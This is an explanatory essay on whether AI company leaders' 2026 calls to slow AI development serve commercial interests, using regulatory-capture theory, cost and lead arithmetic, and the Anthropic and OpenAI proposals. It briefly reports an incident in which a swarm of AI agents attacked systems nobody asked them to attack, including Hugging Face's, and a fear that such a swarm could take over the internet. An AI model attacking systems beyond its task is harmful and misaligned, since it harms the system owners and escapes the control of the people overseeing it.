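# Commercial Motives in Calls to Slow AI Development, and How to Weigh Them Against Safety Concerns

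## Calls to slow AI and the charge that they serve their authors

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival American companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down for safety. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which make Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, so their leaders know the technology firsthand. They also have a lot of money at stake, and a rule that slowed AI could benefit a company already in the lead. Critics pointed this out within hours. Anyone who has to take a view on a slowdown, whether as an official, a journalist or a voter, has to decide how much weight to give that criticism.

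At 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI's parent company SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Late that night David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and had been the White House "AI czar" until March, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that failing to do so would show their call to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry,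 or some firms in it, instead of the public.

### What the speakers asked for

The idea of slowing AI was more than three years old by then. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and work on less powerful systems could continue. None of the leading labs paused training as the letter asked.

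The signatories wanted a moratorium, or pause, on developing AI beyond a stated level, either for a set time or until conditions are met. American politicians have also used "moratorium" to mean a halt to state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

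Most calls in 2026 were for pacing, which means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without halting development. In June, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

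Amodei gave two reasons for going further in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

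His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

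A second round of calls came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept outside evaluators on their premises. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, to keep it from ever becoming complete, and pace frontier progress more generally. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) highlighted that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block a training run or a release.

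On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model with a perplexity of ten does about as well as one that had narrowed each next word down to ten equally likely candidates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a lab that broke the rules.

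The difference between halting AI development and pacing it is less clear in these proposals than in the speakers' descriptions of them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", yet his outline includes compulsory waits and a government power to stop a particular model. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman describe look more like a moratorium, since no lab could go beyond one until it had met the conditions. It is unclear whether these thresholds would ever hold anyone back, because their levels are still unspecified.

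### The charge and the first replies

Sacks objected to the terms. He argued that the companies were themselves the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for a government approval process that would supersede product liability law, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product. Constantin (2026) reported these remarks in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

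Daring an AI company to slow down alone is a poor test of its sincerity. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research organisation, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to do so alone, for fear that a rival would take advantage. An insincere company would refuse as well. Refusing to slow down alone is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, though refusing to take a step that a company could take alone with little sacrifice is stronger evidence.

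After the November proposals, Sacks made a more specific argument. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small firms that build custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year whatever a company's size, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay twice its revenue. VandeHei and Allen counter with the long-standing worry of safety advocates that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That is a reason to cover small models, but it does not show that covering them would leave competition unharmed. Sacks's argument would be much weaker against a law that applied only to frontier developers, the companies at which Amodei aimed his demand for evaluators.

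Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who writes about technology and politics, also criticizes Amodei. Unlike Sacks, who wants less regulation than Amodei does, Karpf wants regulation that the industry has no part in writing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, he cites Anthropic's planned stock market listing, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he makes the more general claim that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

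This seems to be the most careful version of the charge, because it does not require anybody to be lying. People hold sincere beliefs that they act on only when they have little to lose. Karpf's evidence is weaker than his argument, though. Berkowitz reported that, in an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Judged by the share sale, Altman comes out ahead of Amodei, yet he is one of the two men whose sincerity Karpf doubts.

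*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, gives the least charitable account. It concludes that the real motive is "maintaining market dominance", and notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, a Chinese technology analyst, told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown could present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership". The article also describes safety as a pretext for keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei does openly support controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The newspaper is not neutral, however, and the same article praises China's freely downloadable models at length.

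A Trump adviser, an American critic of the technology industry and a Chinese party newspaper have all made roughly the same accusation, though they want quite different things. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' wish for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

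Amodei had anticipated some of this criticism. In September he wrote that Anthropic had long advocated regulation, even when that "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He came closest to answering that accusation in November, when he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, a claim outsiders can try to check. However, he also wrote in the September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic could read that as an admission of commercial motive, but on its own the sentence could equally be a practical remark about what it would take to get competitors to agree.

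VandeHei and Allen offer a different defence. They argue that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, while these companies are begging for them, so "maybe we should believe them." But businesses have often asked for regulation, and economists have a well-developed explanation for this.

### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* is the classic statement of the view that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do. An industry may use those powers to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Politicians need votes and money in return. A small group of firms with a lot at stake will organise to supply them, while the public mostly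 will not notice, because the cost per person is small. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete much.

The critics of 2026 are concerned about the exclusion of competitors. Their charge is also a forecast, because in early December there was still no new federal law on pacing and no regulator to capture. Sacks and the others predict that a rule written to the companies' specifications would favour those companies.

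Stigler's theory leaves out people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulatory agencies, added them in a 1983 article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Parts of the American South banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers, however, did not want people to stop drinking, and would have been content with a law that only closed the shops.

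Yandle has since applied the theory to AI. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle writes that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that a company that helps set the standards for everyone else can also gain an advantage from having moved first. The theory fits this case a little less well, because Baptists and bootleggers were different people and an observer could trust only the Baptists, while critics accuse Altman and Amodei of being both.

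Analysts at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, stress that such alliances "need not be cynical", since people in an industry may share the campaigners' worries about it. Even then, in their view, the costs of compliance fall hardest on small firms and newcomers, and established firms gain. They also describe a motive that has little to do with rivals, which is that an industry expecting harsh rules may propose milder ones first. A company with that motive would want some regulation, but not too much. This fits September 2026 well, when members of Congress were pressing for action, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

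The theory explains who backs a rule and who profits from it, but a rule that enriches bootleggers can still be a good rule. The theory doesn't show whether drinking on Sunday did any harm, and the Baptists may have been right that it did.

### Three claims in one call

A call for a slowdown makes at least three claims: that a danger exists, that going slower would reduce it, and that the proposed rule is the right way to go slower. These claims can be judged separately, though people often accept or reject them together. In 2023, for example, Amodei was already warning Congress about the risks of AI, but he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He writes that it would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks that even an extra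 year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

The critics divide along the same lines. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objects to who would set the pace. The *Global Times* reporters grant that some safety concerns are legitimate. Sacks doubts the danger itself. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, the case for a slowdown fails, but whether he is right does not depend on Amodei's motives.

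Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker gains if people believe it is a fallacy, which logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. An example is arguing that AI is not dangerous because Amodei gains if people believe it is. Whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet depends on the agents and the internet's defences, not on Anthropic's share price. The same is true of the claim that slowing down would help, and even of the claim that a given rule is a good one. Opponents' interests don't prove them wrong either. Sacks is a technology investor, but his investments do not make AI dangerous.

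Facts about motive still have a legitimate use. The philosopher Douglas Walton held that ad hominem arguments can be reasonable when the issue is how far to rely on someone's word. A speaker's interests hardly matter when anyone can check the steps of the argument, but they matter a good deal when the speaker says "trust me, I have seen the test results". A roofer who reports a leak stands to gain from it, but the householder can go up to the attic and look. She can probably also judge whether a repair would stop the water. If the roofer says that only a whole new roof will do, she would be wise to ask someone else.

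People outside the companies can examine some of the evidence for the danger. Martin notes that researchers at two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, but outsiders cannot test models that only insiders have used. Listeners have to rely on the speakers for this kind of evidence, so the speakers' motives are relevant, including the suspicion that frightening scenarios make good advertising. But speakers also have a commercial motive not to give such warnings. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the September statements.

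*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, argues that because the labs kept accelerating after earlier warnings, people should "ignore anything from the labs regarding risks of AI". Ignoring the labs' warnings avoids the fallacy of concluding that they are false, but it also discards evidence that only the labs have. Giving the warnings less weight is usually better than giving them none, and how much less should be calculated.

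Motive matters most for the choice of rule. Many different rules could slow AI by the same amount but differ enormously in who would bear the costs. A company that proposes one of them knows its own costs much better than any legislator does, and it can favour itself through details that look technical, such as which developers the law covers, what counts as passing an audit, and whether a company that passes is then safe from lawsuits. It can do this without saying anything false about danger. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators working inside Anthropic, and how much, given that the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. A legislator who fully accepts Amodei's warning could still want someone else to decide how the evaluators are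 paid.

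## Working out who would gain from a given slowdown

Nobody can say whether a slowdown would profit the company asking for it without knowing what the rule would require. Two rules could slow AI by the same amount, and the same company could gain from one and lose from the other. Most proposals follow one of six designs or combine several of them:

- a cap, under which nobody may train a model better than today's best
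- a freeze, which stops every developer where it stands
- licences or audits with fixed costs
- a slower pace that the leading companies agree on
- limits on foreign models, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- restraint by one company alone

A company can gain from a slowdown by earning more or by moving ahead of its rivals, and it can do one without the other. For example, a rule that costs every developer money can still help the developer it costs least, because its rivals lose more.

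### What a pause does to a lead

People usually measure a lead in AI by the number of months a follower would need to match what the leader has now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of an industry newsletter, reports Amodei's own estimate that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival, and both improve at the same speed unless a rule stops them. After a pause, the leader will be ahead by three months, minus the months it stood still, plus the months its rival stood still.

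| Rule | Leader stops for | Rival stops for | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month cap at today's best level | 2 months | 0 months | 1 month |
| Four-month cap at today's best level | 4 months | 1 month | none |
| Six-month freeze on everyone | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Leader stops alone for six months | 6 months | 0 months | rival leads by 3 months |

A cap on model capability hurts the leader first. A rival can keep working until it reaches the same level, but then it must stop too, so the worst outcome for the leader is a tie. A freeze of all development preserves the whole lead, and the leader can keep selling the best model while saving the cost of training the next one. The companies behind it lose, especially new ones, which may not have a model to sell.

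Real pauses would be more complicated. Companies that are behind learn a lot from the leaders, so a rival might slow down once it had nobody ahead to copy. During a freeze on training, companies could keep building data centres, and whoever built the most would pull ahead when the freeze ended.

The size of the lead matters too. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies did not, a twelve-month American lead would shrink to six months, but a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit. Two people who agree about the danger could disagree about an American pause only because they estimate the lead differently.

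The open letter of 22 March 2023 asked for a six-month cap on AI development at the level of GPT-4, which would have held back OpenAI and left everyone behind it free to catch up. Musk, who signed the letter, was starting an AI company. Nevada's business register lists him as the director of X.AI Corp., incorporated on 9 March. Journalists found the filing in April, Musk announced xAI in July, and the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November. By xAI's own account, the first Grok model did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests and worse than GPT-4. So the cap would not have restricted anything xAI built that year, and six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have been very useful to the company.

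Musk therefore stood to gain as a challenger trying to take market share from the companies ahead of him. A freeze on everyone would have hurt him, since xAI had no model in March 2023. His potential gain doesn't establish why he signed. He had been warning about AI in public since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, and many of the other signatories were academics who weren't building companies.

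A leader loses the most by stopping alone, because nothing keeps its rivals from overtaking it. Those rivals gain whether or not they are more careful. The leader may recover some of that loss. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, at his request, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He says that customers sometimes respond similarly, and that these effects are stronger for a company in the lead. That gives a sincere company a reason to want to lead, but it is also a convenient belief for the head of a leading company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Even if the effect is real, better recruitment would have to help a great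 deal to make up for six lost months.

### Rules that cost rivals more

Licences and audits may not slow development of the best model much, but they change the cost of competing. In a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule also raises a competitor's costs, the competitor has to charge more or sell less straight away, and the company can take the competitor's customers or raise its own prices. The company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own costs. By contrast, a company that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost has to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

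Suppose two companies sell the same AI service for $10. A new rule adds 50 cents to the large company's cost of providing it and $2 to the small company's. If the small company raises its price to $12 to cover this, the large one can charge $11 and still be cheaper. Customers of both companies would then pay more, and the large company would earn 50 cents more on each sale than it did before the rule.

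Audits and licences are mostly fixed costs, which is why Sacks expects them to favour large companies. At $10 million a year, compliance would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion and 50 per cent from one with $20 million. The small developer would probably close, sell itself to a larger one or never start. Fixed costs help large companies mostly by reducing the number of competitors, because they do not make any single sale more expensive.

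The large developer may gain less than critics think. If the rule closed twenty of these small developers, their customers would have $400 million a year to spend elsewhere. A large developer that won 5 per cent of that spending, or $20 million, and kept 60 per cent of it after costs would earn $12 million. After paying $10 million for compliance, it would be $2 million better off, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The motive would be much stronger if one of the twenty might have grown into a serious rival. But an audit requirement of this size would not drive out OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's main competitors now.

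An exemption for small developers changes the result. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The developer with $20 million in revenue would normally pay nothing. The heaviest burden would typically fall on a company just over the $500 million threshold, for which the $10 million compliance cost is 2 per cent of revenue. That is still forty times the share that the largest developer pays, but few companies would shut down because of it. Exempt companies would gain an advantage over large ones because they would have no compliance costs. A company approaching the threshold would have a reason to stop growing for a while.

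Anthropic proposed fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which do not favour large companies the way a fixed cost does. A 1 per cent fine would be $200 million for the developer with $20 billion in revenue and $200,000 for the one with $20 million.

### Sacks's objection and the replies to it

Sacks accepts part of the case for an exemption but doubts that it would last. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOPs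 to train, 100 times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵.

His objection is strong against a law that uses only the computing threshold, but weaker against Anthropic's June framework, which would exempt a start-up that crossed the computing threshold until it also crossed one of the financial thresholds. Parekh reads Amodei's November outline as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exclude most of the firms Sacks has in mind.

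Fixed thresholds in a law would cover more companies every year, because computing gets cheaper and successful companies grow. Congress could avoid this with a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the computing used for the largest existing model. But then a model as dangerous as today's best would no longer be covered within a few years, because other models would have become larger. Safety advocates who worry about small models would object, because they think the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how its size compares with other models'.

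Exemptions may not work even for the companies that qualify. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on AI safety, both exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute that this frees them from higher compliance costs. Their customers could still impose those costs. For example, a bank that receives an audit report from a large AI supplier may start to demand one from every supplier.

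In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks added that large labs can bear fixed costs most easily "when their product is a single model family". If an audit costs $500,000 per model, a lab that produces four models a year pays $2 million, while a firm that adapts 200 models for its clients pays $100 million. Whether the firm would face that bill depends on how the law treats adapted models. Every adapted version could be a frontier model if the law counts the computing that went into the original, but almost none would be if it counts only the computing that the firm adds. An official could start testing Sacks's objection by checking how the draft defines a frontier model.

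### When the leaders slow down together

An agreement among the leading companies could get them out of the prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes. The table below gives invented payoffs for two labs, A and B, each of which can slow down or race. The payoffs cover everything a lab cares about, including profit and safety, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A +20, B +20 | A −20, B +30 |
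| **A races** | A +30, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

If B slows, A gets 30 by racing and 20 by slowing. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −20 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets −10. If both slowed, each would get 20, so an agreement to slow that both labs kept would be worth 30 points to each.

A mutual slowdown is hard to sustain. A penalty of 15 points for racing would be enough, because racing alone would then bring 15 instead of 30, and racing together would bring −25 instead of −10. Slowing would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. A lab that really wants to slow down therefore has a good reason to ask for a law instead of relying on promises. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei giving the same reason for wanting a law. He writes that even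 if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

The same numbers describe a price cartel if slowing means keeping prices high and racing means cutting them. Both companies lose money if both cut prices, and both do well if neither does, but a company does best by undercutting the other. Cartel members therefore need enforcement as much as two safety-minded labs do, and would be just as glad to have the government provide it. An observer who knows only that the leading labs would all gain from slowing together, and that they want a law to hold them to it, cannot tell a cartel from a sincere safety agreement.

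In a cartel, the 20 points come from customers, who pay more for the same product, whereas in a safety agreement they come from avoiding disasters, which also benefits the public. A real agreement could easily produce both kinds of gain. Fewer training runs might reduce the danger, and they would also save the labs money and let them sell each model for longer before a rival made it obsolete. The agreement's terms give some indication of which gain matters more. A limit on training more capable models is obviously connected to safety, but an agreement on prices or on who may sell to which customers is not. Whether competition law allows even a limit on training is a separate question.

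Companies outside the agreement gain if they can keep working at full speed. If the leaders work at half speed, a challenger three months behind gains half a month on them every month and catches up in six months. If the challenger also has to work at half speed, it needs six months instead of three to reach the leaders' current level. Slowing the whole industry therefore makes a lead last longer, and leaders who agree to slow down have a strong reason to want everyone else to do the same.

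### Limits on open-weight and foreign models

Restrictions on open-weight models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, which run only on servers their developers control. A free model a few months behind the best would limit what those companies could charge, because customers who can wait do not have to pay much. Developers that release their weights, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, would lose, as would start-ups and researchers who build on free models, many of whom have no wish to compete with the leading labs.

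Limits on foreign developers divide the industry differently. Amodei wants to combine a domestic law with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights and research secrets. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can let a follower catch up cheaply. Mowshowitz lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. American AI developers would gain from a longer lead over their Chinese rivals. American chip companies could lose customers, which may explain why Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dissented when the leaders of the AI labs endorsed pacing in September.

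There is also a safety argument for these controls. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the American lead disappears, which would alarm many people with no financial stake in Anthropic. A measure can serve commercial and safety motives equally well, so its details may be more informative than the general idea. For example, a ban on distillation that also applied to American start-ups would protect the leading American labs from domestic competition without slowing China.

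### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November outline combines several of these designs, and Anthropic would gain from some parts and lose from others. The first principle is a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, along with disclosure of serious incidents. The second is testing by government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other national security risks. The third is the requirement to admit embedded evaluators.

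All three create fixed costs, and Anthropic has already begun to pay some of them. Amodei writes that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs and would clearly raise the costs of rivals without them, whatever the motive. The advantage over OpenAI would be small, since Altman has promised evaluators the same access, but it would be larger over a company still trying to reach the frontier.

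The second principle also includes a power that could seriously harm Anthropic's business. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the June framework, Amodei asked that governments be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. In November he extended this proposal to training and internal use. Governments would probably use such a power first against the most capable models, and a leading company whose model they blocked would lose time while its rivals caught up, much as it would under a cap.

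In between, Anthropic had proposed something much milder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the confidential draft that Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the labs could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

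Bullock's and Sacks's criticisms imply opposite changes. Cheap, undemanding audits that a start-up could easily afford would be bad for safety, while strict audits by licensed evaluators would protect the public better but favour large companies because they cost more. Both men could be right about different parts of the same bill, but a legislator who fixes one problem may well make the other worse.

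The October draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said that its wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This answers one of Sacks's complaints from September, that the labs wanted an approval process to replace product liability, because a company mainly seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for a law that left it open to lawsuits.

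The fourth principle, the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days only on models with significantly greater capabilities. Its effect on competition depends on which model the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the company's own previous model, every frontier developer has to wait and their ranking stays roughly the same. If it is compared with the best model in the industry, only the company that advances the frontier has to wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule uses the second comparison, with a much shorter wait of 14 days.

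If the new model would double the speed of a company's research, a 90-day wait would make the company lose 45 days of progress, or half of a three-month lead, with every new generation of models. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would avoid that version of the rule, but it might be happy with the first version, under which its rivals would wait too.

The fifth principle is to pace AI progress across the industry. Parekh describes it as a series of capability thresholds that would stop companies from training or deploying a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day.

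### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's proposal amounts to a cap that lifts for one lab at a time, as each proves its safeguards. Suppose the leader reaches the limit and needs four months to prove its safeguards. Its rival arrives three months later, also needs four months, and passes in month seven, so the leader is still three months ahead. But if the rival can adopt the leader's methods and needs only one month, both pass in month four and the lead is gone. The leader would then have a commercial reason to keep its safety methods secret, which a safety rule should not encourage. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring each lab to publish the methods it relied on, though this would make the rule less attractive to the leader.

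The choice of measure also affects who gains. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it measures after pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity does not depend on this second stage. He argues that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A lab especially good at reinforcement learning could keep improving its models without reaching the limit.

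Kaplan works for OpenAI's competitor, so he may have a commercial reason to prefer another measure. But his argument is easy to check, and he published Anthropic's figures alongside it. OpenAI had released its figures first, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). With figures from both companies, outsiders could work out which of them a particular limit would stop first, but only once somebody names an initial limit. Constantin reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious labs from falling behind. That is plausible, but it would be equally true of a limit that OpenAI expected its rivals to reach first.

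A limit on computing power would favour the companies that use it most efficiently. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a better basis for pacing development than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power.

### Questions to ask about a proposal

Someone judging a particular rule can get a long way with a few questions:

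- What would happen without this rule? The alternative may be no law at all or a much stricter one.
- Where does the speaker's company stand now, and how many months is it ahead or behind?
- Who would have to stop, and could the companies behind them keep working?
- Which costs stay the same whatever a company's size, and do they apply to each company or to each model?
- Who is exempt, and will they still be exempt in three years?
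- What does the rule measure, and which company could improve its models without affecting that measurement?
- Which of the requirements does the speaker's company already meet?
- What else does the speaker own or sell, such as chips, data centres or shares in a rival?

Whether a company would gain from a slowdown can depend on what the slowdown is compared with. Amodei's outline would impose new costs on Anthropic compared with no law, but it would be less burdensome than the pause and ban that Senator Sanders wants. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so stricter legislation has become more likely. However, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Since nobody can be sure which comparison is right, a careful analysis would make both.

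Only some safety rules favour the leading company. A freeze usually does, but a cap does not, and audits help large companies only if small ones have to pay for them too. AI companies' interests also differ. A rule on open-weight models could help Anthropic and hurt Moonshot, and strict export controls could help Anthropic and OpenAI while reducing Nvidia's sales.

A rise in a company's share price after it calls for a slowdown doesn't by itself show that the company would gain from one. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei published his outline, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. A critic could take this as the market's estimate of what the rules would be worth to the company, but investors were also learning about Anthropic's own precautions that morning, and shares in AI companies had fallen after the September calls. Comparing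 Anthropic's shares with those of its competitors over the same few hours would be more useful, since a rule that raised rivals' costs ought to help Anthropic and hurt its rivals.

The most serious error is to treat a foreseeable gain as proof of intent. Almost any rule helps somebody, so by that standard nearly every supporter with a stake in a rule would be acting in bad faith. Musk would have gained from the 2023 pause whether he signed the letter out of fear, ambition or both. Anthropic would gain from a law requiring embedded evaluators whether it invited evaluators in because it was concerned or because it expected such a law. It makes more sense to ask whether the speaker would support a version of the rule that is just as safe but less profitable for them. Amodei, for instance, could say whether he would support a speed limit that applied only to the leading company, even if that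 company was Anthropic.

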